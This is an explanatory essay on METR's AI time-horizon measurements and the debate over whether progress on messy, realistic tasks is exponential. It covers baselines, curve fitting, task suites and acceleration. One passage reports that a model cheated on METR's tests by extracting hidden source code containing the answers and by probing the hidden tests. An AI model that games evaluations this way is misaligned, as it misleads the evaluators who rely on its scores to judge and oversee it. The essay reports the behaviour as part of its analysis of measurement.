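# Whether AI progress on realistic, messy tasks is exponential

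## The chart and the dispute about it

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) is a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. In March 2025, a METR team led by Thomas Kwa and Ben West published a chart of AI progress. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) calls it "the most famous chart in AI" in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. Each point on the chart represents one AI model. The horizontal axis shows the model's release date, and the vertical axis shows the length of task it can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

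On the chart, OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, is at two seconds, according to emptysqua.re's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a review of METR's paper. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, is at 50 minutes, and OpenAI's o3, from April of that year, is at nearly two hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that by November 2026 the figure for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was about a human work week.

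The dispute is about the tasks behind the chart, not about whether the climb is steep. METR built the chart mostly on problems from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and chose self-contained ones that a program can grade. Most paid work has features these problems lack, such as unclear goals, irreversible mistakes, and feedback that comes late or never. Researchers call these features messiness. AI may be improving at a different pace on messy work than on METR's problems, but people often conflate the two in public debate.

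### Benchmarks, agents and time horizons

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to test AI models, counting how many each model gets right. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a podcast interview, one of METR's researchers says that models usually do badly on a benchmark at first, then developers improve them until the best models get nearly everything right. The benchmark is then saturated, meaning it no longer separates a good model from a better one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, points out that a benchmark also can't separate a bad model from a terrible one, because both score zero. It concludes that a single benchmark cannot show a long-run trend, because models spend so little time in the middle of its range.

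METR got around this by putting very easy and very hard tasks on one axis, measured by how long they take a person. Rein gave AXRP some examples. Picking the file most likely to contain a password from a few file names takes a person a few seconds, and GPT-2 could do it. Writing a script of 20 or 30 lines to process a small data file takes an experienced data scientist a few minutes. In one of the longest tasks in the original set, an engineer has to repair a neural network whose embeddings (the lists of numbers it uses to represent words) have been scrambled. Tasks of that kind take around eight hours.

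For the longer tasks, METR tests models as agents. An agent is an AI model that uses tools in a loop, taking a step, getting the result and taking another until it finishes or runs out of budget. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which METR predicts the agent will succeed at a given rate, such as 50% of the time. METR estimates this length by fitting a curve to the agent's successes and failures. The 80% horizon is shorter than the 50% horizon because it requires a higher success rate.

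The hours in a time horizon measure how hard a task is. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tries to prevent readers from taking the name to mean that an agent with a two-hour horizon works for two hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

METR's own set of tasks has also had trouble with saturation. The first version of the estimates, TH1, dates from March 2025, and METR enlarged the set for TH1.1 in January 2026. By May it was warning readers that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the current version, TH2, on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. TH2 adds far longer tasks and some that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026),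 which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review.

### Exponential growth on a logarithmic scale

A quantity grows linearly if it gains the same amount in every month, and exponentially if it multiplies by the same factor in every month. The doubling time is the calendar time in which an exponentially growing quantity doubles. If the horizon is H₀ today and the doubling time is d, then after a time t the horizon is

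H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

With a doubling time of four months, the horizon grows eightfold in a year and 64-fold in two.

Numbers like these are hard to show on a linear chart. If the vertical axis were one metre tall and ran from zero to 40 hours, o3, at nearly two hours, would be about five centimetres up. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 50 minutes, would be about two centimetres up, and GPT-2 would be a seventieth of a millimetre above zero. Almost everything before 2025 would look like a flat line.

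A logarithmic scale avoids this by giving equal distances to equal multiples, so that the step from one minute to two is as tall as the step from ten hours to 20. From two seconds to 40 hours is about 16 doublings, and on a one-metre logarithmic axis each of them gets about six centimetres. Claude 3.7 Sonnet now stands some 65 centimetres up. The scale also turns exponential growth into a straight line, which one can see by taking the logarithm of both sides of the formula:

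log₂ H(t) = log₂ H₀ + t/d

The right-hand side is a starting height plus a constant times t, so its graph is a straight line. A shorter doubling time makes the line steeper. If the points curve upwards, growth is faster than exponential, and if they curve downwards, it is slower.

Sixteen doublings between early 2019 and late 2026 average about one every six months, but METR's estimates for recent years are shorter. Rein told AXRP in September 2025 that the doubling time since 2019 had been seven months. For models released since 2023, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put it at 131 days, and Faisal gives about 3.6 months for the November update. These figures cover different periods and task suites, so they do not by themselves show a steady speed-up. Four months is a reasonable round figure for the recent doubling time.

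A logarithmic axis shows every doubling of task length as the same size, but some doublings may be harder for an AI than others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician William Fithian (2026) found that going from three minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

### Level and slope

A trend line's level (how high it is at a given date) and its slope (how fast it rises) both matter for the dispute. A hypothetical example shows how differently they behave. Agents today have a 50% horizon of 40 hours on tidy tasks, doubling every four months, and a 50% horizon of five hours on messy tasks, an eighth as long.

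| | Today | In one year | In two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy tasks, doubling every 4 months | 40 hours | 320 hours | 2,560 hours |
| Messy tasks, doubling every 4 months | 5 hours | 40 hours | 320 hours |
| Messy tasks, doubling every 8 months | 5 hours | about 14 hours | 40 hours |

If messy tasks share the four-month doubling time, agents need three doublings, or 12 months, to make up a factor of eight. Messy tasks then stay a year behind tidy ones, and the two lines run parallel on a logarithmic chart. Agents' current performance on tidy work would therefore predict their performance on messy work next year.

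If the messy horizon instead doubles every eight months, it doubles only three times in two years, while the tidy horizon doubles six times. The gap between them grows from a factor of eight to a factor of 64, and the delay grows from one year to two. Progress on messy tasks is still exponential in this case, but it is slower. After two years the messy horizon is 40 hours rather than 320, an enormous difference for someone planning around it.

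So a low level on realistic work weakens the fast-progress view less than it may seem to, provided that the slope is the same. If horizons double every four months, even a thousandfold gap equals about 40 months of progress. This matters because METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several factors of ten. In the other domains it has examined, it reports similar exponential trends at different levels.

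The doubling time is much less sensitive than the horizons themselves to errors in the estimates of how long tasks take humans. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in these human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or about five months of progress at the recent pace. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR's stronger human testers took the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

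### Three questions that people confuse

One question is whether the trend METR has measured is exponential. This question covers only past progress on the kind of task in METR's suite, and one can answer it by fitting curves to the data. Rein told AXRP that an exponential fits very well, though whether a single exponential covers the whole period is debatable. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with roughly threefold before 2024, which means the doubling time fell from about seven and a half months to a little over three and a half.

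Showing whether the trend holds on realistic tasks requires data beyond METR's original points, however well a curve fits them. The slope might differ on these tasks because developers have made much of their recent progress with reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward that works best when a program can check success quickly and easily. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a clear acceleration in several measures of AI progress, but cautioned that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose results are harder to verify. METR has begun to test models on such tasks, and they do worse on those that call for judgment. However, METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish, Newsroom America reports.

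The early part of an S-shaped curve looks just like an exponential, so a good fit to the data so far doesn't show when, or whether, growth will flatten. *METR Time Horizons* predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Forecasters have also underestimated progress, as Ajeya Cotra (2026) admitted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, within two months of making predictions for the year.

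Someone can consistently accept that horizons on gradable software problems have grown exponentially, doubt that the same is true of running a project, and have no view about 2028. The prediction that AI will soon handle year-long projects in ordinary jobs requires the trend to hold on realistic tasks and to continue. An agent's failure at a messy task today is evidence about how well agents currently do messy tasks, but it does not show that progress on them is slow or that progress on tidy tasks has stopped.

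### Boosters and sceptics

The boosters read the charts as a sign of fast and continuing progress in real work. They point out that the trend has lasted for years and has recently sped up, and some think it will speed up further because AI now helps to build AI. The subtitle of *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) states the extreme version of this view, that if the acceleration compounds, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". Cotra works at METR but wrote the piece in a personal capacity, and it is more about the speed of AI research at Anthropic than about the chart.

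Sceptics doubt that the charts carry over to real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) calls AI's real-world capabilities impressive, but argues that the real tasks OpenAI's and Google's models can handle are far shorter than extrapolations of the METR chart imply, and that the gap is widening. Naam bases this on figures the two companies have published about their own internal use of AI.

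Some of the extrapolations Naam criticizes use a second scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from 41 benchmarks into a single measure of general capability. Epoch AI, which produces the index, found that the best score has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, though on a linear scale of points rather than a logarithmic scale of hours.

The two camps disagree less than their headlines suggest about how well agents currently handle realistic work. METR reports that agents did worse on the messier tasks in its original study, and that their performance drops substantially when people, rather than automatic tests, judge the whole of the work. The camps disagree more about whether progress on realistic work trails the chart by a fixed delay or falls further behind each year.

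## How a time horizon is measured

To measure an agent's time horizon, METR times skilled people on a set of tasks and has the agent attempt the same tasks several times. The statistics that turn the results into a horizon are simple, but getting trustworthy human times is much harder, especially for tasks that take days.

### Timing people

Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the method in a March 2025 paper, which gives examples of METR's tasks ranging from three seconds to eight hours. One nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a program that simulates molecules. One eight-hour task is to speed up a tool that tests trading decisions on past data by writing code for a graphics chip. The goal is to make the tool run 30 times faster without breaking any of its functions.

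METR hires contractors to do the tasks, and the time they take on a task is its human baseline. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as possible. Most attended one of the world's top 100 universities, and on average they have about five years of experience in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity.

If several people complete a task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times, which for n people is the nth root of their times multiplied together. Suppose three people finish a task in one, two and four hours, and a fourth gives up after six. METR leaves out the failed attempt. The other three times multiply to eight, whose cube root is two, so METR counts this as a two-hour task. The ordinary average of the three times would be two hours and 20 minutes. One very slow time raises a geometric mean less than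 it raises an ordinary average. Nine months after the paper, one of its main authors put the difference at about 25% across the suite, in a note for METR on the method's limitations.

When a task has no reliable human times, METR uses an expert's estimate or the time somebody took while testing the task for faults. For one group of machine-learning research tasks, it instead fixes the time at eight hours and measures how good people's results are. An agent passes one of these tasks if it matches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

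### Fitting the curve

Before the test, METR tries the model on a small development set of tasks and chooses a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and runs it in a loop. It then does six independent runs of each task (the original study did about eight), with limits on time and on how much text the model can process. Each run counts as a success or a failure. If a task has a sliding score, METR sets the pass mark at human performance. Reviewers also look for runs in which the model got its score through a loophole, and rescore them if necessary.

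METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% on very short tasks to near zero on very long ones. If t is the task's human time, the agent's predicted probability of success is

p = σ(β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The fitting program finds the values of h and β that best match the recorded successes and failures. When t equals h, the bracketed term is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. β controls how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer.

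Take a made-up agent with h = 4 hours and β = 0.6. A one-hour task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so the predicted probability is σ(0.6 × 2) = σ(1.2), or 77%. Other lengths work the same way:

| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 92% |
| 1 hour | 77% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 23% |
| 64 hours | 8% |

The 80% horizon is the task length at which σ(x) = 0.8, so x is about 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31 doublings, and a task 2.31 doublings shorter than four hours takes 48 minutes. The made-up agent's 80% horizon is therefore about a fifth of its 50% horizon, a ratio typical of the real models in the original study.

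Since h and β determine the whole curve, the 80% horizon is calculated from them rather than measured separately. An agent that gets better at very long tasks can get a lower 80% horizon, because the extra successes flatten the curve. METR acknowledges this in its note and says a more flexible curve would be better for anyone with enough tasks to fit one.

Fithian has since fitted more flexible curves to METR's data. These curves predicted success on unseen groups of tasks better than a standard logistic model did on all 12 measures compared. The horizon estimates changed most for models with horizons between two and 15 minutes, and some of those estimates moved outside METR's published intervals. These models are now old, so the correction affects the history of the trend more than the latest estimates.

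METR estimates the uncertainty by bootstrapping. It randomly redraws the groups of related tasks, the tasks within them and the runs, fits the curve again, and repeats this thousands of times. The 95% interval covers the middle 95% of the resulting horizons. METR learns much less about an agent from six attempts at one task than from single attempts at six tasks, because repeated runs usually have the same outcome. Fithian found that all of an agent's runs on a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, whereas a model with independent runs would predict about 60%.

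The last step is to plot each model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons. Kwa, West and colleagues trust the line's slope more than any single horizon, because errors are largely shared between models. If the suite contains tasks that are unusually easy for their length, every model's horizon comes out too long, and the line moves up without getting steeper.

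### The task suites

TH1 had 170 tasks. Of these, 97 came from HCAST, a METR collection of software tasks that take people between one minute and 30 hours. Seven came from RE-Bench, the set of machine-learning research problems for which METR fixes the time at eight hours. The other 66 were new single-step tasks that take between one and 30 seconds. METR added these because models from before 2023 could do almost none of the longer tasks, and without them it could not have put GPT-2 on the chart.

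METR drew on more than 800 human attempts totaling 2,529 hours. People nearly always succeeded at the very short tasks, but on HCAST and RE-Bench they succeeded in about half of their attempts (286 of 558). That leaves an average of three to four successful attempts for each longer task with a measured time. Another 21 HCAST tasks had no measured time.

For TH1.1, in January 2026, METR added 73 HCAST tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, bringing the total to 228. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but only five of them have measured human times, down from six. The other 26 have estimates. Fithian counts 29% of the times across the whole suite as expert judgment, so the estimates are concentrated among the longest tasks, the range the best models have now reached.

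On the new suite, GPT-5's time horizon rose from two hours and 18 minutes to three hours and 34 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5's rose from four hours and 49 minutes to five hours and 20 minutes. The horizon of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. Because the older models' horizons fell and the newer models' rose, the trend line became steeper, and the doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131.

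The tasks don't account for all of this, since METR also switched testing software and included fewer models in the new estimate. But in its own comparison, METR attributes only a small part of the changes to the software. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and it had no rigid rule for choosing them. So a reasonable revision of the task list can shorten the doubling time by a fifth, though the new figure is within the old one's margin of error. A change of 20 or 30 days may therefore reflect the choice of tasks rather than a change in AI progress.

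### Saturation and TH2

TH1.1 made the estimates more precise at first. The upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate under TH1 to 2.3 times under TH1.1. But the interval was wide again for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. Its 50% horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That range spans more than three and a half doublings, or over a year of progress at the recent pace. Cotra did not take the 12-hour estimate literally.

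The suite had only 19 software engineering tasks with an estimated length above eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. To locate the 50% point, METR needs enough tasks that the agent usually solves and enough that it usually fails. Because there are only a few failures among the longest tasks, the random redraws sometimes leave most of them out, and the fitted curve then puts the 50% point at a much longer task length. This is why the interval extends much further above 12 hours than below it.

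METR issued its May 2026 warning about measurements above 16 hours when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart. METR was also having trouble deciding which runs counted as successes. In June, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected rate of cheating of any public model it had tested with its standard scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer, and in another it used intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. The model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated such runs.

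Kinniment and colleagues wrote in the title of their November report on TH2 that capabilities "are getting harder to measure", but the new suite does restore room at the top of the scale. Faisal uses it to report a work-week horizon (roughly 40 hours) and a doubling time of 3.6 months.

Most of the human times in TH2 are estimates, because timing three or four people on a single 40-hour task takes up to a month of skilled labour, and more if half of the attempts fail. The "work week" in the headline is therefore mostly somebody's judgment of how long the work would take, although the agents' successes and failures were observed.

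### Objections to the human times

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, has called METR's benchmark the best one available for extrapolating to very capable AIs. Posts about METR's chart often imply that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. If the times measured for humans are wrong, comparisons between AI and those workers may be wrong too.

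The contractors are new to each task, so they can take longer than someone who has worked on the same software for years and knows where everything is. METR measured this difference on a small set of real problems from its own software projects. Contractors took five to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. The agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would.

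This is a serious objection to reading a 12-hour horizon as a day and a half of an experienced employee's work. If the same ratio applied, work that takes a contractor 12 hours would take the maintainer between 40 minutes and two and a half hours. The ratio comes from a handful of tasks and probably varies a great deal between jobs, so this is only a rough guide. METR agrees that its human times, which it compares to those of a new hire or a freelancer, probably overstate how long an expert would need. On the chart, a constant factor of five to 18 would lower the whole line by the equivalent of nine to 17 months of progress, at one doubling every four months, without changing its slope.

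Pay could also distort the times. A contractor on an hourly rate earns more by working slowly. A bonus for finishing quickly would reduce this problem, but it might also encourage people to abandon tasks that were going badly, and METR excludes abandoned attempts. Slow work would make the horizons too long. It would change the slope only if people wasted a larger share of their time on long tasks, which is possible because wasting half the time is harder on a ten-minute task than on an eight-hour one.

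METR's contractors are skilled but not exceptional. METR acknowledges in its limitations note that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster. This matters most for predicting when AI could take over AI research, because AI would have to match engineers who are faster than the contractors whose times set the scale.

Leaving out failed attempts has the opposite effect. In the example with four people, the fourth worked for six hours without finishing, which is evidence that the task can take more than six hours. METR still counts it as a two-hour task. METR argues that people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task's length, but it agrees that including the failures would make the measured times longer. About half of the attempts at the longer tasks failed.

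ErnestScribbler quantified this in the November 2026 reanalysis. METR treats each human time as exact, while the reanalysis accounts for the small number of attempts, the failures, and the tasks that no human completed, and includes this uncertainty in its estimates of the horizons and the doubling time. Counting the failed attempts raises the horizons by between 28% and 47%, equivalent to six to ten weeks of progress. METR's treatment of failures therefore makes agents look slightly worse than they are, but the difference is small compared with the gap between contractors and maintainers.

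The intervals around the horizons widen by only 14% in the reanalysis, even with just three or four successful attempts per task, because random errors in the times of different tasks mostly cancel out. Systematic errors do not, so they could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3, although the doubling time always changed by less than 10%.

### When errors in the human times change the slope

An error affects the slope only if it is larger for long tasks than for short ones. METR argues in a note that even this would not matter much for the long-run trend, because the tasks differ in length by a factor of roughly 10,000, or a little over 13 doublings. If the longest tasks really take half as long as METR thinks, and the times for the shortest are correct, the true range is about 12 doublings instead of 13, and the doubling time is about 8% longer. For the same reason, it makes little difference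 whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds.

The same error changes the estimated doubling time more over a shorter period. In TH1.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, has a horizon of one hour, and Opus 4.6, from a year later, has one of about 12 hours. That is nearly 3.6 doublings in a year, or one every 3.3 months. If the long tasks take half as long as METR thinks, the true horizon of Opus 4.6 is six hours, and the doubling time for that year is 4.6 months. Growth is still fast, but much of the apparent recent acceleration could come from error in the guessed times.

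METR raises this worry in its own note and credits it to a colleague, Tom Cunningham, who pointed out that a systematic error in the lengths of long tasks could lead METR to misjudge the acceleration in 2025. The problem is larger in TH2 because its tasks are longer and most of their times are estimated. Estimates that were consistently 50% too high would not change the doubling time, but estimates that were about right for ten-hour tasks and double the true length for 100-hour tasks would make it too short. Hardly anyone has measured how long the 100-hour tasks take, so it is hard to know which case is closer to the truth.

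METR's stronger contractors may have taken on the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler could not test this. If so, they would have finished those tasks faster than a typical contractor, making the tasks look shorter than they should. Agents that solved them would then be credited with shorter tasks, and the trend would look too slow. METR could help settle this by publishing which contractors attempted which tasks, and ErnestScribbler has asked for that data.

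The long-run slope is therefore fairly reliable. Nobody has found an error in the human times nearly large enough to make the growth since 2019 slow. The level of the horizon is much less certain, and so is the exact doubling time over the last year or two. METR takes a similar view of its own work in its note, where it says the numbers it most needed to get right were the long-run slope and the date at which an extrapolation reaches one month of work, rather than the horizon of any particular model.

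### Training for the test

Another objection, which would apply even if METR had timed everyone perfectly, is that AI developers can train their models on similar tasks. METR keeps many of its tasks private, but it has published descriptions and examples, so developers know what kinds of tasks are in the suite. A company that wanted a longer horizon could build thousands of exercises in debugging, machine-learning engineering and cybersecurity, and train its models on them. It might do so even if it didn't care about METR's chart, because the same training improves coding agents, which are a valuable product.

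According to the limitations note, any task that a program can grade can also be used to train models with reinforcement learning. To build gradable tasks that do not overestimate performance on real work, METR would have to make them more realistic than the ones AI companies train on, which the author considers hard. METR also mostly creates tasks that models cannot do yet but may manage within one or two years. It tries to make them equally fair to people and models, but the author acknowledges that choosing tasks this way could introduce a bias.

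Targeted training could make the slope itself misleading. If companies put more effort each year into tasks that resemble METR's, horizons on the suite will grow faster than on other work. Better measurements of how long the tasks take humans would not reveal the difference, because the agents would still be solving tasks of the stated length.

METR's test on its own software problems is some evidence against a narrow version of the objection, that the agents were just recalling answers. Models could not have seen those problems in training, and the agents still did about as well as the contractors' times predicted. But METR ran that test for the 2025 paper, before most of the recent growth, and it too covered only software. A model with heavy training in software engineering would do well on both sets of problems and might still be much worse at everything else.

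## Whether the measured trend is exponential

If METR's horizons are right, the remaining question is what curve they follow over time. On a logarithmic chart, they could lie on one straight line, on two lines with a bend between them, or on a curve that keeps getting steeper. METR's method doesn't favour any of these in advance. As Fithian points out, METR estimates the horizons without using release dates, so the exponential growth comes from the data.

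### Linear, exponential and hyperbolic curves

Kwa, West and colleagues compared linear, exponential and hyperbolic curves for models released from 2019 to early 2025. A hyperbolic curve reaches infinity on a definite date, T. Its simplest form is H(t) = a / (T − t), in which each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

The exponential fitted very well, with release date accounting for at least 96% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon (R² ≥ 0.96). The other two curves fitted badly. One can see why by drawing each curve through two points, GPT-2 (two seconds, February 2019) and o3 (110 minutes, April 2025), and reading off the horizon it gives for GPT-4 (March 2023).

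| | GPT-4's horizon |
|---|---|
| Linear curve | 73 minutes |
| Exponential curve | 7 minutes |
| Hyperbolic curve | 6 seconds |
| METR's measurement (TH1) | 5.4 minutes |

METR's own fits use all the models and are less crude, but the result is the same.

The comparison is much weaker against curves that resemble an exponential, such as the double exponential, in which the growth rate increases over time. With the right parameters, a double exponential is almost identical to an ordinary one, so it can always fit about as well or better. Kwa, West and colleagues had only 12 frontier models and decided that a curve with more adjustable parameters would probably fit the noise. Their result rules out a straight line and a simple hyperbola, but not a growth rate that slowly increases.

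### Why a coming plateau would be invisible

The data are no better at ruling out a logistic curve, which starts like an exponential and then levels off at a ceiling. If E is the exponential and K is the ceiling, the logistic is

H = E / (1 + E/K)

A logistic curve is nearly the same as the matching exponential while the exponential is far below the logistic's ceiling. Suppose the ceiling is a time horizon of 400 hours. When the exponential reaches 40 hours, the logistic is at 36, or 9% lower. With a four-month doubling time, the logistic is two and a half weeks behind, and METR's confidence intervals for recent models are far too wide to reveal a gap that small. Thirteen months later, the exponential would be at 400 hours and the logistic at 200, and the slowdown would be fairly easy to see.

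The data cannot test whether the trend is logistic. METR calls the logistic a poor fit because it has seen no evidence of slowing, but its better reason for leaving the curve out is that small differences in the early data can produce wildly different ceilings. A logistic fitted to the chart today could plateau at 100 hours or at 100,000, and neither estimate would be reliable.

### The change of slope

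A single exponential should have about the same doubling time whichever years one fits. METR's estimates get shorter as the starting date moves later. METR gives these figures, with 95% intervals for some of them:

| Models released | TH1, days | TH1.1, days | Growth per year (TH1.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 (162–223) | 196 | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 (129–211) | 131 (107–161) | 7-fold |
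| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 | 17-fold |

All three rows include the newest models, so they are not successive stages. METR did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 for TH1.1, and the 196 days in the first row comes from combining the old estimates for those models with the new TH1.1 estimates. The combined points fit a straight line slightly less closely than the old ones did.

There were signs of a faster recent trend in the original study. o3 was above the long-run line by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006), and a trend fitted only to models from 2024 had a doubling time of about three months. But the study had only seven frontier models from 2024 and early 2025, and Kwa, West and colleagues said they could not tell whether the faster trend was noise.

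### How the choice of tasks changes the slope

The move from TH1 to TH1.1 shortened the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth. The change is visible in two models released two years apart. On TH1, the November 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 8.5 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 had one of 289 minutes, which is 5.1 doublings, or one every 147 days. On TH1.1, their horizons are 3.6 and 320 minutes, which is 6.5 doublings, or one every 116 days.

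Nearly nine tenths of the apparent speed-up between the two versions of the suite comes from a lower estimate for GPT-4, an old model, and very little comes from higher estimates for new models. METR retested only 14 of its 33 models, so each old model has a lot of influence on the trend line.

The old estimates are also sensitive to the choice of tasks. Fithian found that tasks of between two and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI models, and GPT-4's horizon is within that range. If that is right, replacing a few tasks can move a model's horizon from four minutes to 15 even though the model hasn't changed. This makes 2023 a poor starting point for a trend line, though it is the first year with models that can do much of the suite.

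A different set of tasks can change the slope even more. Kwa, West and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a standard benchmark of real software problems from public code projects, and got a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on their own suite. They doubted the benchmark's human completion times, which were annotators' guesses. Four problems that annotators had put at under 15 minutes took people 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes when METR timed them. Underestimating the time for easy problems lowered the horizons of the weaker, older models and made the trend steeper.

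The exact doubling times of 131 and 89 days are not very reliable. There is stronger evidence that the doubling time has shortened, since it is shorter for later starting dates on both versions of METR's task suite.

### One exponential or two

In the summer of 2025, it was still reasonable to think the underlying pace hadn't changed. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) put the doubling time at 135 days for that year, compared with 185 in 2024 and about 210 historically. But it noted that the data were also consistent with a one-time jump at o3, followed by growth closer to the old rate. It projected a doubling about every 170 days over the next two years.

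A one-time jump can make a fitted line steeper even if growth before and after it is the same. If horizons double every seven months, and a new training method also quadruples them halfway through a two-year period, the period contains 3.4 ordinary doublings and two extra ones. The average doubling time is then 4.4 months, and extrapolating from it would greatly overestimate growth in the following year.

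In April 2026, Epoch AI tried to distinguish a jump in AI progress from a change of slope. It fitted eight types of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola, to each of four measures of AI progress, including the ECI and METR's horizons, which it put on a logarithmic scale. It fitted each curve to the earlier models only, checked how well the curve predicted the next six months, then added another data point and repeated the test. This is stricter than checking how closely each curve matches the data it was fitted to, because a curve that matches those data only by fitting their noise will usually predict badly.

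Epoch AI best predicted METR's horizons, the ECI and an index of mathematics benchmarks by fitting one straight line to reasoning models and another to all other models. Reasoning models, which first appeared in 2024, write out long chains of working before they answer. Their line showed a one-off jump and a slope two to three times as steep. Several accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not settle on an exact growth rate, but a single straight line did worse on all three measures.

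The fourth measure came from WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems that allows models only five attempts and no outside tools. A single straight line fit the scores best. Perhaps companies had not trained their models for such problems, which would fit the idea that the acceleration came from reinforcement learning on tasks a program can check. However, the WeirdML data covered only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so Epoch AI would probably have missed a bend.

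### Reinforcement learning as a temporary boost

If reinforcement learning caused the steeper slope since 2024, that slope may last only as long as companies can keep scaling up reinforcement learning quickly. A company that uses 1% of its training compute for reinforcement learning can increase that amount tenfold and add only 9% to the total. At 10%, another tenfold increase nearly doubles the total. After that, reinforcement learning can't grow much faster than total training compute. The trend would then return to roughly its earlier slope, but horizons would stay higher than the old trend predicted.

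Kwa, West and colleagues wrote in 2025 that training models to act as agents might bring a one-time gain from the easiest improvements, though they thought it more likely to speed up the trend. Redwood Research was concerned that further reinforcement learning on the same underlying model might bring smaller and smaller gains.

Epoch AI's two lines can't be used to tell a temporary boost from a lasting one, because both look like a steeper slope until the temporary boost runs out. Epoch AI also found that, within the same few months, companies used more reinforcement learning, models began to produce long chains of reasoning, and companies let models use more computing power when answering. Only the first of these changes has to do with the share of training compute, so some of the faster growth could continue even if reinforcement learning does hit its limit.

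### Growth faster than exponential

Many people who follow the chart expect it to curve upwards eventually. Kwa, West and colleagues give an argument for this. An AI that could do every task human experts can do, however long, with at least a 50% success rate would have an infinite 50% horizon. An exponential never reaches infinity, so if anyone ever builds such a system, horizons must at some point have grown faster than exponentially.

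The argument doesn't show when this would start. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, gives a reason to expect it fairly early: the planning and error correction an AI needs for tasks of several weeks should also be enough for tasks of several months. Cotra adds that long projects are easier to divide than short ones. Several people can't usefully share the debugging of one failing test, but a month of software work often breaks down into shorter pieces. If that were true of all long projects, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size. Cotra thinks this approach probably won't fully work, partly because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task.

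Redwood Research expected this effect to matter a lot in the long run, but not much before AI could do one-month tasks with 80% reliability. It gave a 10% or 15% chance that the effect would double the average pace before then, and reported that Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put the chance at about 35%.

The AI 2027 scenario included a faster-than-exponential curve that could be checked early. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, reported that GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. A commenter replied that AI 2027's curve put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of 2025, and called the result strong evidence against that curve. No model got close that year. Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about five hours, and 80% horizons are usually about a fifth as long, which suggests an 80% horizon of about one hour. This is evidence against a curve that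 steepens sharply and soon, but not against one that steepens later.

The results for the next model, Opus 4.6, were also inconclusive. Todd notes that its 50% horizon was slightly above the trend since 2024 but well within the margin of error, while its 80% horizon was on the trend or slightly below it.

Growth slightly faster than exponential would be very hard to detect at first. If the first doubling of the time horizon took four months and each later one took 10% less time than the last, the horizon would grow about 10.5-fold in the first year, compared with eightfold if every doubling took four months. METR's uncertainty intervals are much wider than that difference. After 40 months, though, the accelerating curve would reach infinity, while the steady exponential would have grown about a thousandfold.

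### A one-year check

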